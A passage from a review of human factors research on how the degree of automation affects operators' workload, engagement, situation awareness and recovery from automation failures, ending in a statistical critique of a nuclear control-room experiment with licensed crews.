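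Endsley and Kaber conclude more broadly that removing people from carrying out actions makes recovery worse. But the computer carried out the actions alone at seven of the ten levels, and only the two with a queue stood out. Limiting the queue to one box would test the two explanations, because the computer would still carry out the action but the student could not plan ahead. The data are also limited, with about six failure trials per level if each student did only two.

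The advance queue looks like a confound, since a computer can carry out actions without one. It also helps explain why the meta-analysis found almost no relation between degree of automation and recovery in this experiment (tau = 0.025), because a harmful feature that appears at levels 3 and 8 will hardly affect a rank correlation.

### Experiments in which workload rose

The meta-analysis lists this experiment as one of two in which workload clearly rose with the degree of automation, with a tau of +0.80. That is hard to reconcile with Endsley and Kaber's finding that workload was lower when the computer selected the options, which it did alone at levels 8, 9 and 10. If workload were lower at those three levels and equal at the other seven, tau would be −0.68.

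The meta-analysis team most likely entered the workload ranking in reverse order. The awareness score for the same experiment, +0.60, has the expected sign, because students understood the situation better at level 6 and levels 8 to 10. Reversing the workload score would change the pooled average from −0.24 to −0.38, with a two-tailed p of just under .05, making the pooled evidence that automation lowers workload somewhat stronger.

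Kaber and Endsley attribute the better understanding at those levels to the lighter task. Students who had to monitor, plan and select may have had too little time to look at the boxes. In this task, a higher degree of automation helped awareness by removing work, contrary to the usual prediction that it harms awareness.

A telerobot experiment by Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000) shows that lighter work does not always have this benefit. In the meta-analysis scores for this experiment, workload (−0.78) and awareness (−0.63) both fell as automation increased. Recovery also got worse (−0.41), while routine performance improved a little (+0.32). Like the box task, this experiment gave people a single task, so the number of tasks can't explain why awareness fell here but rose in the box task.

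The other experiment with rising workload, in *Effects of Automation of Information-Processing Functions on Teamwork* (Wright and Kaber, 2005), has a score of +0.91. Team members also have to coordinate with each other, and automation can change how much coordination they need. A result from teams may therefore be weak evidence about a person working alone with a machine.

*What to Automate* (2013) offers a clearer case of automation adding to workload. It compared auditory alerts with driving automation for people operating a vehicle remotely. Some of the automation was adaptive, meaning it turned on and off as conditions changed. Adaptive automation lowered workload for people with the alerts but raised it for people with the driving automation.

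The higher workload with driving automation may not come only from its higher degree of automation, because driving automation and alerts also helped with different parts of the job. Driving automation covers a later stage than alerts do. An alert signals when to look, while driving automation leaves people to look for themselves and to deal with a vehicle that sometimes drives itself. The alert group performed better and worried less than the driving-automation group but reported more time pressure and effort, a difference that a single workload score would hide.

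### Adding a second task

An operator with one task and a capable aid may have nothing to do in the time the aid saves, unless the researchers add a second task.

Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, combined a control task with a monitoring task. They varied both the level of automation and how long it was active. Low, intermediate and high levels ran for 20%, 40% or 60% of the time, and participants worked manually for the rest. They compared these conditions with fully manual and fully automated control. Kaber's dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, seems to describe the same experiment, with 30 participants, five levels and a row of gauges as the monitoring task.

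The level of automation mainly determined performance and awareness on the control task. Low-level automation gave the best performance, while intermediate levels improved awareness but not performance or workload. The share of time under automation mainly determined workload and performance on the second task. People monitored better when the computer handled the control task for longer.

The amount of work that automation removes depends on both variables:

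work removed = share of time automated × share of work removed while it is on.

Suppose a low level of automation removes a third of the operator's work while it is running, and a high level removes 90%. If the low level runs for 60% of the time and the high level for 20%, the "low" condition removes slightly more work overall (20% of the total, compared with 18%).

This design therefore nearly separates the level of automation from the relief it provides. But it also made an effect of level on workload hard to detect, because people worked by hand for 40% of the time even in the longest cycles. So the weak effect of level is poor evidence that high and low automation are equally demanding when they run continuously.

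The meta-analysis gives this experiment a workload score of −0.60, as if workload fell when the degree of automation rose. Since the share of time that automation was running was the main influence, the score may largely reflect the comparison between manual control and automation that ran for the whole session.

### Time and order

Frequent handovers can make a job harder even when the total amount of automation stays the same. In *Pilot performance and preference for short cycles of automation*, Scallen, Hancock and Duley had pilots do a tracking task that switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. The pilots managed fuel and monitored the system by hand throughout. In a five-minute run, control of the tracking task switched 19 times with the shortest cycle and 4 times with the longest, although the computer did the tracking for about half the time in both.

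Every pilot worked under all nine combinations of the three cycle times and three levels of tracking difficulty. Cycle time and difficulty both affected tracking. An experimenter who compares an aid that switches often with one that runs steadily is therefore also comparing two schedules, and the schedule alone can change performance.

Fatigue and practice also build up over a session, so the order of the conditions matters. Researchers usually counterbalance, giving different participants the conditions in different orders. The 2026 air traffic study, *Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer*, instead kept its three phases in one fixed order, with the low-automation baseline in the middle and the malfunctions last. Twenty professional controllers took part, and the researchers analysed data from 17.

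Let a be the benefit of the automation, m the effect of the malfunctions and t the change from one phase to the next due to practice or fatigue. If t is constant, the differences in performance are

second phase − first phase = t − a

third phase − second phase = t + a + m.

The researchers can't calculate a from two equations with three unknowns. Without the malfunctions, m would have been zero and they could have solved for both a and t. Letting half of the controllers start with the baseline would also have helped.

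The high-automation phases added seven tools, and only some of them dealt with conflicts. The conflict solver changed aircraft speeds slightly, and an agenda listed upcoming conflicts. Other tools detected aircraft that left their planned paths, highlighted whichever aircraft was calling, hid details of less relevant traffic and made urgent alerts more noticeable. A data link, active for 60% of the traffic, let controllers exchange messages with pilots without speaking.

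The researchers note that the data link considerably reduced the workload of radio communication. Controllers didn't have it in the baseline phase, but they could have, because sending messages silently doesn't depend on who resolves conflicts. Any difference in workload between the phases could therefore come from less talking on the radio. The malfunctions added another kind of work, because the solver marked some conflicts as managed without resolving them, and controllers could no longer trust its symbol.

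These differences in demand are more troublesome because they can affect the performance score. Every minute, a window prompted controllers to rate how satisfied they were with their handling of the traffic. The researchers divided an expert's rating of the controller by the controller's own rating, then divided the result by the time the controller took to answer. A controller with less radio work could answer sooner and score higher without managing the traffic any better. The ratio of ratings is also flawed because a controller with two ratings of 2 out of 5 gets the same ratio as one with two ratings of 4.

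### Cars that leave the driver free

Studies of automated driving show what people do with spare time when they can choose. Vasta and Biondi's meta-analysis compared manual with partially automated driving in 41 studies (19 on real roads and 22 in simulators) with 1,482 participants.

Workload did not differ significantly between manual and automated driving, but drivers were more likely to look away from the road and do other things, such as use a phone, when the automation was on. Vasta and Biondi excluded studies that gave drivers a side task only during automated driving, so the researchers' instructions are unlikely to explain this result.

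Drivers may have used the capacity that automation freed for side tasks, which would leave total workload about the same. Or supervising the car may be about as demanding as driving it. One study in the review found higher workload with partial automation, and its authors attributed this to the effort of supervising for a long time. Other studies found lower workload or no change. An average change near zero fits either explanation. To decide between them, an experiment would have to keep side tasks the same in both modes.

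An earlier review, *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014), found a much larger reduction in workload. It combined ratings from 32 studies on a scale from 0 to 100%. Adaptive cruise control keeps a distance from the car ahead but leaves the steering to the driver, while highly automated driving controls both.

| Driving mode | Average rated workload | Tasks completed on an in-car display |
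|---|---|---|
| Manual | 43.5% | 100% (reference) |
| Adaptive cruise control | 38.6% | 112% |
| Highly automated | 22.7% | 261% |

Cruise control automates part of the driving but reduces rated workload by only about 5 points. A driver who still steers has to look at the road and make corrections at least every three seconds, which leaves little time for anything else. When the car also steers, workload is about 21 points below manual driving and drivers complete more than twice as many display tasks. The display figures come from 12 studies.

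The two reviews may disagree because the drivers had different duties. In principle, drivers can stop watching the road in a highly automated car but not in a partially automated one. However, de Winter and colleagues counted any system that controlled both speed and steering as highly automated, so some of their drivers may still have had to watch. The measures also differed, because Vasta and Biondi combined ratings with reaction times and recordings of the brain, heart and eyes.

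De Winter and colleagues also left out workload ratings from studies in which the automation ran for less than 75% of the drive, because long periods of manual driving would dilute the ratings. The 2004 experiment with the second task supports that choice, because workload in that experiment depended mainly on how long the automation ran.

They found that drivers with automation noticed more of their surroundings than manual drivers when they had a reason or an instruction to look, but less when they used the spare time for something unrelated to driving. An experiment that gives only the automated group a film to watch could therefore find a loss of awareness that the same automation would not cause in an attentive driver.

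### When the remaining work is the same

The most useful comparisons automate one task and keep the manual tasks alongside it the same in every condition. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* describes a flight experiment that did this. Pilots always performed the tracking and monitoring tasks manually, while the researchers varied the automation of a targeting task. With partial automation, the computer found and identified the target and the pilot released the weapon. With full automation, the computer also released the weapon.

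Pilots made more tracking errors when they did the targeting by hand than with either form of automation. This agrees with the 2004 experiment, in which people monitored better when the computer handled the control task for longer. Automating one task seems to free operators' capacity for other tasks that stay the same, at least when the automation runs for long enough.

The evidence that each further increase in automation frees more capacity is weaker. The pilots responded faster on the monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation, although full automation left them less to do. Griffiths and colleagues' resolving aid spared students most of the manual work but did not significantly lower their rated workload. It is reasonable to expect lower workload when automation replaces manual work and adds little checking or planning, but a higher degree of automation does not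 guarantee it.

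## Is lower engagement a confound or the cause of poor recovery?

An operator with less to do may also become less engaged, processing the automated task less actively. Many researchers think this is why people recover badly when automation fails. If they are right, engagement is a mediator, and equalising it would remove part of the effect these experiments are meant to measure. But a long, dull session also lowers engagement, and researchers decide how long a session lasts. If one condition has longer, duller sessions than another, engagement is part of a confound.

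### Four explanations for a slow recovery

The best-known explanation is based on the generation effect. People who choose an action must first work out what is happening, and they remember the situation better afterwards. When the machine chooses, people skip that thinking and have to work out the situation after a failure. The 2014 meta-analysis explained its boundary between information and action this way.

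The main rival explanations don't depend on choice. Operators may be out of practice at the manual work, or they may have stopped looking at the raw data and so notice the failure late. They may also just be bored or tired. These explanations lead to different predictions:

| Explanation | First failure | Later failures | After extra manual practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators no longer choose | Slow recovery, even with an alarm | Still slow while the machine keeps choosing | Little change, because practice doesn't reveal the current situation |
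| Operators are out of practice | Clumsy recovery, even with an alarm | Better after each repair by hand | Much better |
| Operators look less | Late detection, but good recovery after an alarm | Earlier detection until trust returns | Little change |
| Operators are bored or tired | Worse after a long quiet period | Better if the failure wakes people up, worse as tiredness builds | Little change, or worse if the practice is tiring |

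### Endsley and Kiris

In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system (software that imitates a specialist's decisions). They varied how much control people kept and then made the expert system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure, and people who kept more control lost less awareness.

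Manzey and colleagues report that the group whose expert system acted only with the person's consent slowed down the most. Asking people to approve each decision therefore does not guarantee a good recovery.

Endsley and Kiris concluded that a shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause of the lower awareness, but they inferred this shift and did not measure it directly. They also named other possible causes of poor recovery, including lost skills, poor vigilance and changes in the feedback operators receive. The link between low awareness and slow decisions doesn't show that one caused the other, since reduced attention could cause both.

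### What the Berlin students checked

Manzey and colleagues came closer to measuring engagement in their experiment with a simulated life-support system. Students had to click on a reading to see it, and each reading stayed visible for ten seconds. The software logged the clicks, so the researchers could compare what students checked with what they needed to check.

Students opened about 93.5% of the necessary readings, with no significant difference between the three aids. With all three aids, they gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, which suggests that the decline mostly reflected growing experience.

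The most automated aid did reduce one kind of checking. To confirm the most complex diagnoses, students had to operate the controls and see how the system responded. Students with the most automated aid, which carried out the repairs, completed fewer of these steps, although most still opened the readings. They also issued the correct repair order after 20.9 seconds on average, compared with 28.3 seconds for the group that received only a diagnosis and 28.5 for the group that also received a list of actions. All three aids gave the same diagnosis, so the researchers think students with the most automated aid accepted it more readily. Some of the time difference might also be because confirming a repair is quicker than selecting one from a menu.

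As described earlier, students who had used the most automated aid fell behind in the final block, when everyone worked without an aid. They had trouble keeping the oxygen level in range and were the only group that did not improve at it (p < .05 for the difference in change). They were not significantly worse at diagnosing faults, which an alarm still announced.

This pattern fits lack of practice better than the other explanations. The students who fell behind were the only ones who had not operated the controls during the automated blocks. The alarm alerted everyone to the faults, and boredom should have slowed diagnosis as well. The generation effect predicts worse recovery for students who received a list of actions than for those who had to plan their own, but those two groups recovered about equally well. With only 14 students per group, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate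 difference.

A day-and-night experiment from the same laboratory tests the fatigue explanation. It compared a diagnostic aid with one that also carried out repairs. Participants' average sleepiness on a seven-point scale was 2.4 by day and 4.7 at night.

| Checking while the aid was on | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary readings opened | 92% | 97% |
| Time spent checking a diagnosis | 19.6 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
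| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 7 of 16 | 1 of 16 |

Tired students were more careful, which is the opposite of what a simple fatigue explanation predicts. An exact test on the counts in the last row gives p = .04, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The students also reported more effort at night and responded more slowly on a secondary task.

At night, students with the more automated aid nevertheless had more trouble returning to manual work than students with the diagnostic aid. The two groups had checked their aids about equally, so less checking can't easily explain the difference. Fatigue alone can't explain it either, because both groups were equally short of sleep. Perhaps fatigue does most harm to skills that people haven't been using. But students with the diagnostic aid had both chosen and carried out their own repairs, so this experiment can't separate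 the effect of practice from the effect of choice.

### Taking away the choice

The case for choice is stronger in a process-control experiment at Idaho National Laboratory. *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) used a simulated chemical plant to compare manual control, full automation and two conditions in between. With intermediate automation, the software proposed actions, the operator chose one and the software carried it out. With adaptable automation, the operator decided which of four broad tasks to hand to the software.

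Full automation gave the best performance in normal operation but the worst awareness and fault handling. Intermediate automation preserved fault handling about as well as manual control did, even though the software carried out the actions. The generation effect explains that result, but a lack of hands-on practice doesn't. However, full automation removes the need to read the proposals as well as the need to choose among them, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of choosing. Le Blanc and colleagues measured awareness and workload, so any role for engagement is again an inference.

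Adaptable automation, which lets people decide what to delegate, was no better than intermediate automation for awareness or fault handling. If choosing helps, the benefit may come from choosing individual actions, which requires people to understand what is happening at that moment.

Some evidence also suggests that choosing helps awareness when nothing fails. The review *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* describes a study in which Marquez and Cummings compared paths that operators chose themselves with paths that software proposed. The software improved performance but significantly reduced awareness.

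*The Benefits and Costs of Low and High Degree of Automation* (Tatasciore, Bowden and colleagues, 2020) found a different result in simulated submarine tracking. Students tracked other vessels with an aid that either gathered and analysed information or recommended decisions. Late in the task, the researchers either removed the automation or made it give wrong advice. The aid that recommended decisions improved performance and lowered workload, and it did not reduce awareness or return-to-manual performance any more than the other aid did. The generation effect should appear in this comparison, because only one of the aids recommended decisions.

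The same team's *Should We Just Let the Machines Do the Work?* (2022) compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out. Students whose aid acted for them were less likely to notice its wrong classifications. However, compared with students who had no automation, they were no less aware and performed no worse when they returned to manual control. If students were looking less, we would expect them to miss more errors without getting worse at the manual task. These experiments measured performance, awareness and workload, so they too give only indirect evidence about engagement.

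In the box task described earlier, Endsley and Kaber found that students had better awareness when the computer selected the options, possibly because the students then had less to do. The generation effect predicts better awareness when students select the options themselves.

People can also respond more slowly when software takes over an earlier stage of the task. In *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*, Mercer, Gomez and colleagues had eight retired air traffic controllers resolve conflicts that they detected themselves in one condition and that software detected in the other. The controllers issued a solution within 30 seconds of detection in 59% of cases when they had found the conflict themselves, and in 49% when the software had found it.

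The 10-point gap is weak evidence that active involvement helps, because the conditions also differed in other ways. When the software detected conflicts, it hid all the traffic until one came up, so controllers then had to take in a whole screen of aircraft, sometimes with overlapping labels. When controllers detected conflicts themselves, timing started when they pressed a key to report one, and they might already have been thinking about a solution.

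### Why an engagement score does not settle causation

Griffiths and colleagues asked students to rate four aspects of their state, including engagement, every three minutes. A state can explain the effect of automation only if it differs between the groups and also affects recovery. None of the four clearly meets both conditions.

| Rated state | With the resolving aid | Odds of resolving a missed conflict, per one-point rise above the student's own average |
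|---|---|---|
| Workload | Somewhat lower (p = .08) | 1.75 times lower |
| Fatigue | No difference | 1.40 times lower |
| Trust | Much higher | 1.36 times higher |
| Engagement | Somewhat lower (p = .05) | No significant change |

Fatigue harmed recovery but did not differ between the groups. The groups differed in trust, but recovery improved when trust rose, so higher trust should have helped the students with the resolving aid. The workload result is also evidence against the idea that people fail because they have too little to do.

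Explaining the lumberjack effect through these ratings has a more basic problem. The groups differed significantly in how long they took to resolve missed conflicts, but none of the four states predicted that time in an analysis of both groups together.

Engagement did predict it within the resolving group. Students who were one point more engaged than average resolved missed conflicts 3.39 seconds faster. The size of the possible mediated effect follows from multiplying this figure by the difference in engagement. If students' average ratings had a standard deviation of 2 points (an assumption), the groups differed by about 0.28 × 2 = 0.56 points, and

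0.56 × 3.39 seconds = 1.9 seconds,

or 16% of the 12.1-second gap. Even this small share is uncertain. Engagement had eight chances to predict recovery across two groups, two outcomes and two ways of comparing ratings. If it had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one would still be significant about a third of the time.

The direction of cause is also unclear. The 3.39-second result uses each student's average rating over the whole session, including ratings made after some of the failures, and catching a missed conflict could make a student feel more engaged. Another analysis avoids this problem by comparing ratings from shortly before each failure with the student's own average. Those ratings did not predict recovery, but a single self-rating is imprecise, so the analysis may have missed a real effect.

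Adding engagement to a statistical model can even make automation appear to affect recovery when it doesn't. Suppose that half of the students in each group are keen, and that keen students recover in 40 seconds and the others in 50, regardless of which aid they use or how engaged they are. Suppose also that the highlighting aid keeps everyone busy and engaged, while only keen students stay engaged with the resolving aid.

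Both groups recover in 45 seconds on average, so automation has no effect. But the engaged students average 45 seconds in the highlighting group and 40 in the resolving group, because all the engaged students in the resolving group are keen. Comparing equally engaged students would wrongly suggest that the resolving aid speeds recovery by 5 seconds. Measuring keenness and adjusting for it would remove the error in this example, but in a real experiment nobody knows all the traits that affect both engagement and recovery.

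### Changing engagement but keeping the aid

Stronger evidence comes from keeping the aid the same and randomly assigning people to conditions that change their engagement. The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues did this in effect, because only half of the students saw their aid make an early mistake. Among students who then worked for two hours, those who had seen the mistake opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for the others.

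When the aid gave another wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of the 44 students who had experienced its early mistake followed it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. So checking more carefully can improve performance when automation fails, even if the degree of automation stays the same. The early mistake also lowered trust, which may be why students checked more carefully.

Session length made little difference. Six of the 44 students followed the wrong diagnosis after half an hour, and five of 44 after two hours. If boredom were the main cause, the longer session should have produced more errors.

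Click counts still don't measure all of engagement. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 5 had opened every reading they needed, but 4 of those 5 could not correctly report what they had seen. Only 4 of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis had the same problem. The researchers describe this as looking without seeing. But the recall test came after the decision, and noticing a contradiction probably makes readings easier to remember.

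A waiting period may also affect how much people check an aid's diagnoses. In the 2002 experiment, students recovered better with the more automated aid, which gave them a fixed interval to veto its plan. According to Manzey and colleagues, they also spent more time checking that aid's diagnoses. The aid in the 2012 experiment acted as soon as students confirmed, and they confirmed quickly. Designers can choose the length of the wait separately from the degree of automation, so an experiment that varies both together has a confound.

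Other ways of keeping people involved have less support. The 2004 experiment by Kaber and Endsley alternated automation with manual control, but awareness depended mainly on the level of automation and less on how long people spent in manual control. In the flight experiment from Hancock's *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2013), pilots responded faster on the monitoring task when they kept the final action in the targeting task. This may have kept them alert, but it also lowered the degree of automation, and the experiment did not measure engagement directly. Researchers could instead ask operators to predict the aid's next action, which would leave the aid unchanged but add some work.

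Low engagement may not be constant either. *Understanding Is Key*, an observational study of railway signallers who work with automation, found that they switched between active and passive monitoring. They were more often active between interventions and passive in quiet periods. The researchers think signallers process information actively when they expect to have to make a decision. An experiment that never gives people a reason to expect to have to decide may therefore exaggerate the passivity that automation causes.

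Boredom could still affect recovery through mind wandering. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review, notes that people whose minds wander while reading understand less, much like operators who have lost track of an automated task. But in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble*, which tested 16 people supervising automation, mind wandering did not depend on how reliable the automation was, though it was associated with lower engagement. People's minds may wander during any monitoring job, so mind wandering explains an effect of the degree of automation only if it becomes more common as the degree rises.

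### Watching somebody else's choices

A yoked design would test the generation effect more directly. One person chooses the actions, and a second person only watches the same events and actions, at the same times. If both then handle a new situation manually, a difference in recovery can't come from the quality or timing of the earlier actions.

Yoked experiments on learning do not show a general advantage for doing a task over watching it. *The wild ways of conscious will* describes an experiment by Jordan and Hunsinger in which one person moved a dot across a screen while another watched it on a separate monitor. They swapped roles after forty trials. People who had previously controlled the dot misplaced the point where it vanished by more than people who had not, so control had changed their perception without making it more accurate.

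*Watch and Learn* even found an advantage for watching. The experiment assigned 32 people to four groups, and some watched films of others learning two conflicting movement tasks. Watching was better than doing when people had to learn one task after the other, presumably because practising the second task interfered with the first. In *Optimistic biases in observational learning of value*, a reward-learning experiment, people both acted and observed, and observing made their estimates of value too optimistic.

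These tasks are very different from supervising a control room, and none of them involved an automation failure. Still, they make it risky to assume that people always learn better by choosing than by watching.

An automation experiment would also have to separate choosing from manual practice, because the person who chooses an action usually carries it out too. A third group could enter by hand the actions that the first group chose. Comparing this group with the first would isolate the effect of choosing, and comparing it with the group that only watches would isolate the effect of carrying out the actions. An alarm at the moment of failure would remove most of the effect of noticing the failure late.

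### Practice and attention explain more than choice

On the current evidence, the best explanations for poor recovery are less attentive checking when people overlook a failure and lack of practice when they have trouble with the manual work itself. The support for lack of practice is narrower and comes mainly from the life-support task, where keeping oxygen in range is a skill that improves with use. In Griffiths and colleagues' air traffic task, resolving a conflict takes only a few clicks. An extra hour of judging pairs of aircraft did not noticeably speed up recovery with the resolving aid, compared with an earlier experiment.

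The generation effect may still contribute, and the results from Idaho are hard to explain without something like it. But it did not appear in several experiments where the machine took over the choice, so it is a weak basis for drawing a general boundary between automating information and automating action. Boredom and fatigue have the least support as explanations for differences between degrees of automation, although fatigue can worsen recovery with any aid.

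Lower engagement is probably a mediator when it results from the aid taking over the operator's work. It becomes part of a confound when one condition also has a longer quiet period, less time for checking or fewer earlier failures. An experimenter can equalise these features without returning work to the operator, and any remaining loss of attention or practice is part of the effect of automation.

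## Do the effects appear with professional operators in realistic simulators?

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students who had learned the task in a few hours. Nuclear plant operators train for years, work in crews and follow detailed procedures, and any of these could help them when automation fails. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study automation in nuclear control rooms, argue that nobody has convincingly shown the lumberjack effect in work this complex. Their main evidence is an experiment with licensed operating crews, published as *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). More automation had no detectable effect on how the crews handled a failure or on their workload, and it raised their scores on a measure of situation awareness.

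### Eight crews and a stuck valve

The data were collected in 2002 in a full-scope simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. Eight crews of three operators followed procedures for a plant's pressure relief system. Each crew worked once by hand and once with each of three increasingly automated versions of a computerised procedure system, which guides operators through each step.

Each scenario began with about half an hour of testing, in which 16 pilot valves opened and closed. One pilot valve failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The automation could not continue because the plant did not meet the conditions for the next step. The crew was supposed to close the block valve to stop the loss of coolant. A plant disturbance and then an automatic reactor shutdown each brought the relief system back into use, so the stuck valve caused trouble twice more.

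*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) gives test statistics for three of the measures. The F statistic compares the variation between conditions with the variation left over, so a larger F means a clearer difference.

| Measure | With more automation | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | No significant difference | None given |
| Task performance | No significant difference | None given |
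| Workload | No significant difference | None given |
| Situation awareness | Higher | F = 2.68, p = .05 |
| Rated cooperation with the automation | Worse | F = 14.69, p < .001 |
| Rated out-of-the-loop problems | Worse | F = 5.12, p = .003 |

The last two p-values are recalculated from F. Jamieson and Skraaning describe the awareness effect as large, explaining 30% of the variation. That figure comes from a test for a straight-line trend across the four conditions (p = .01). In the overall comparison shown in the table, the effect explains about 11% of the variation.

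These tests also treat the operators as independent. The F values have 63 error degrees of freedom, which fits 22 separate people, whereas eight crews would give 21. But three people in one control room see the same events and talk about them. If the scores within a crew always changed together, each F would shrink to about a third of its size and would have to reach 3.07 to be significant. Rated cooperation would still be significant at 4.9, but the out-of-the-loop ratings (1.7) and awareness (0.9) would not. The actual dependence between crew members is probably somewhere between these two cases. The overall awareness result would probably not be significant even if crew members were fully independent, though the straight-line trend might be.

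### The case against the trade-off

Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the lumberjack effect may hold for simple tasks. They object to designers of power plants and cockpits relying on it, because most of the evidence in the 2014 meta-analysis comes from students. They also doubt that results from simple systems apply to complex ones, which they think differ in kind and behave in ways nobody can predict from the parts.

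An earlier experiment in a French simulator supports the effect only for routine performance. Jamieson and Skraaning found that automated procedures made it more efficient (p = .014), but they found no effect on failure performance, awareness or workload. The published degrees of freedom imply only six participants, and most were engineers rather than licensed operators. Participants worked alone and could ignore the procedure system.

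In a third experiment, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. Experts searched the recordings for moments when operators had lost track of the process and identified 17 probable cases. The researchers examined these cases and concluded that the performance losses they had expected were absent. However, the experiment did not compare high and low automation, so it can't show the effect of more automation.

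In the 1998 Halden experiment, the most interesting of the Halden studies for the question of confounds, the designers deliberately varied automation and work together because they thought the two were inseparable in real plants. They had experts sort realistic scenarios into high and low automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to check the sorting by measuring how many automatic devices were active in each scenario, for how long, and how often operators had to do the devices' work by hand. They could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula they used. They suggest that the level of automation may be an abstraction with no basis in reality.

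That conclusion goes too far. The 1998 result is a good reason not to rank whole scenarios by degree of automation, because dozens of devices go in and out of use in each one. But an experimenter can still change one procedure system and keep the plant the same, as Jamieson and Skraaning did in their main experiment. They also cite several airlines that defined fixed levels of automation for their pilots and then dropped them, because pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic thrust and other features in ways that do not fit a single scale. This is evidence that degree of automation is hard to define in a cockpit, but it provides little information about how well pilots recover.

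### A failed valve or a failed aid

Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment did not properly test the lumberjack effect, which they argue concerns failures of the automation. Here, a valve in the plant failed while the procedure system worked as designed. A proper test would have removed the procedure system or made it suggest a wrong step. If a system helps operators manage faults and does not itself fail, more automation might well improve their performance.

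Jamieson and Skraaning think this definition of failure is too narrow. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) uses the Boeing 737 MAX as its main example. The aircraft's automation worked as its designers intended but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable data. Skraaning calls such events systemic automation failures. Another critic of the Halden experiment, who shares most of Wickens and colleagues' objections, still accepts that the valve failure represents many real automation failures.

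Jamieson and Skraaning have the stronger argument, since the automation stopped and left the crew with a problem, which is enough under the definition of failure performance used here. But the failure was easy to notice, because the crew saw the valve fail during the test and then had to deal with it twice more. The result therefore provides little evidence about silent misses or wrong advice, which caused most of the problems in the student experiments. The fault that the crew had to repair was also what stopped the automation, so the experiment did not test whether operators could take over a procedure that the software had been running correctly until then.

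### Knowing what matters and knowing what is happening

The researchers measured situation awareness with a questionnaire. After each scenario, operators rated how important eight process parameters had been, and the researchers counted how often their answers matched those of experts. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. They also think the scores partly reflect general knowledge of the plant.

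General knowledge can't easily explain why the scores rose, because every crew worked under all four degrees of automation and knew about as much about the plant in each. The objection is much stronger when applied to what the scores mean. A crew may have worked out what went wrong by the end of a scenario, and so known which readings mattered without having followed them while the plant was changing. The software could also have given operators a hint, because the step where it stopped showed which part of the plant needed attention.

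Jamieson and Skraaning respond that nobody has a well-validated awareness measure for this kind of work. They designed the questionnaire to avoid interrupting the crews, and argue that experts keep such information in mind throughout a scenario. They add that the 2014 meta-analysis also used a loose definition of awareness. This complaint is fair, but it is a reason to trust both sets of awareness scores less rather than to trust the questionnaire scores more.

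If awareness really rose, the Halden result matches the students' result in the box task when the computer selected the options. It contradicts the idea that more automation always reduces awareness, but it doesn't show whether operators knew the state of the plant when the valve failed.

### What the operators reported

The operators' ratings fit the lumberjack effect better than their performance does. As the procedures became more automated, operators reported worse cooperation with the automation and more difficulty from being out of the loop. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserved more weight because the questions addressed the experiment's topic most directly.

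Jamieson and Skraaning point out that the lumberjack effect does not predict how operators feel. Unfamiliar software, a dislike of automation or the researchers' own expectations could have lowered the ratings. Operators also knew which version they were using, so their ratings were not blind, whereas response times can be.

Still, experienced operators may notice a risk before it shows in their performance. Operators who find the automation awkward can keep their performance up by checking more or postponing less urgent work. That would normally raise workload. The experiment found no increase, but it had too few crews to rule one out. The ratings are decent evidence that operators disliked the more automated versions, but they only weakly support the claim that operators recovered worse with them.

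### How much eight crews can show

Wickens and colleagues also suspect that eight crews were too few to reveal a difference in failure performance. When each crew serves as its own comparison, the test of two degrees of automation is

t = d × √n,

where n is the number of crews and d is the average difference between the two conditions, divided by the standard deviation of the crews' differences. With eight crews, t has to exceed 2.36 for significance at the 5% level, so the observed difference has to be at least 2.36 ÷ √8 = 0.84 standard deviations. A true effect of that size would reach significance only about half the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, the experiment needed a true difference of about 1.2 standard deviations.

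Few effects in this field are that large. In the air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, the resolving aid slowed recovery by 0.46 standard deviations. An experiment with eight crews would detect an effect of that size about one time in five, if a crew's scores in the two conditions correlate at about 0.5. A higher correlation would improve the odds, but each degree of automation came with a randomly chosen version of the scenario, and differences between the versions added noise. Jamieson and Skraaning acknowledge this problem but note that similar experiments in the same laboratory detected the expected effects.

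In their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning object to calculating power from the results of a finished experiment. They are right, because such a calculation only restates the p-value, but the objection doesn't apply to the figure of 1.2 standard deviations, which depends only on the design. They also concede that power may have been low for response time and task performance, so they added data from two more scenarios. In this larger analysis, whose power they put at 94%, the differences were still far from significant (p = .78 and p = .70).

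The reanalysis makes a very large effect on recovery less likely. But the 94% power is for an effect of some assumed size, and if that size was large, the power to detect a moderate effect could be low. If the extra data came from the same eight crews, they made each crew's average more precise but added no independent crews. A confidence interval for the difference in seconds would be more useful to a designer than either p-value.

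Other researchers have recommended Bayes factors for this dispute. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, so it can provide evidence for "no effect", which a high p-value cannot. Even so, eight crews could not have provided much of it. Suppose they had responded exactly as fast, on average, with two degrees of automation. Under a common default assumption about the size of real effects (a Cauchy distribution with a scale of 0.707), the Bayes factor in favour of no effect would be

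1 ÷ [2e² × (1 − Φ(2))] = 3.0,

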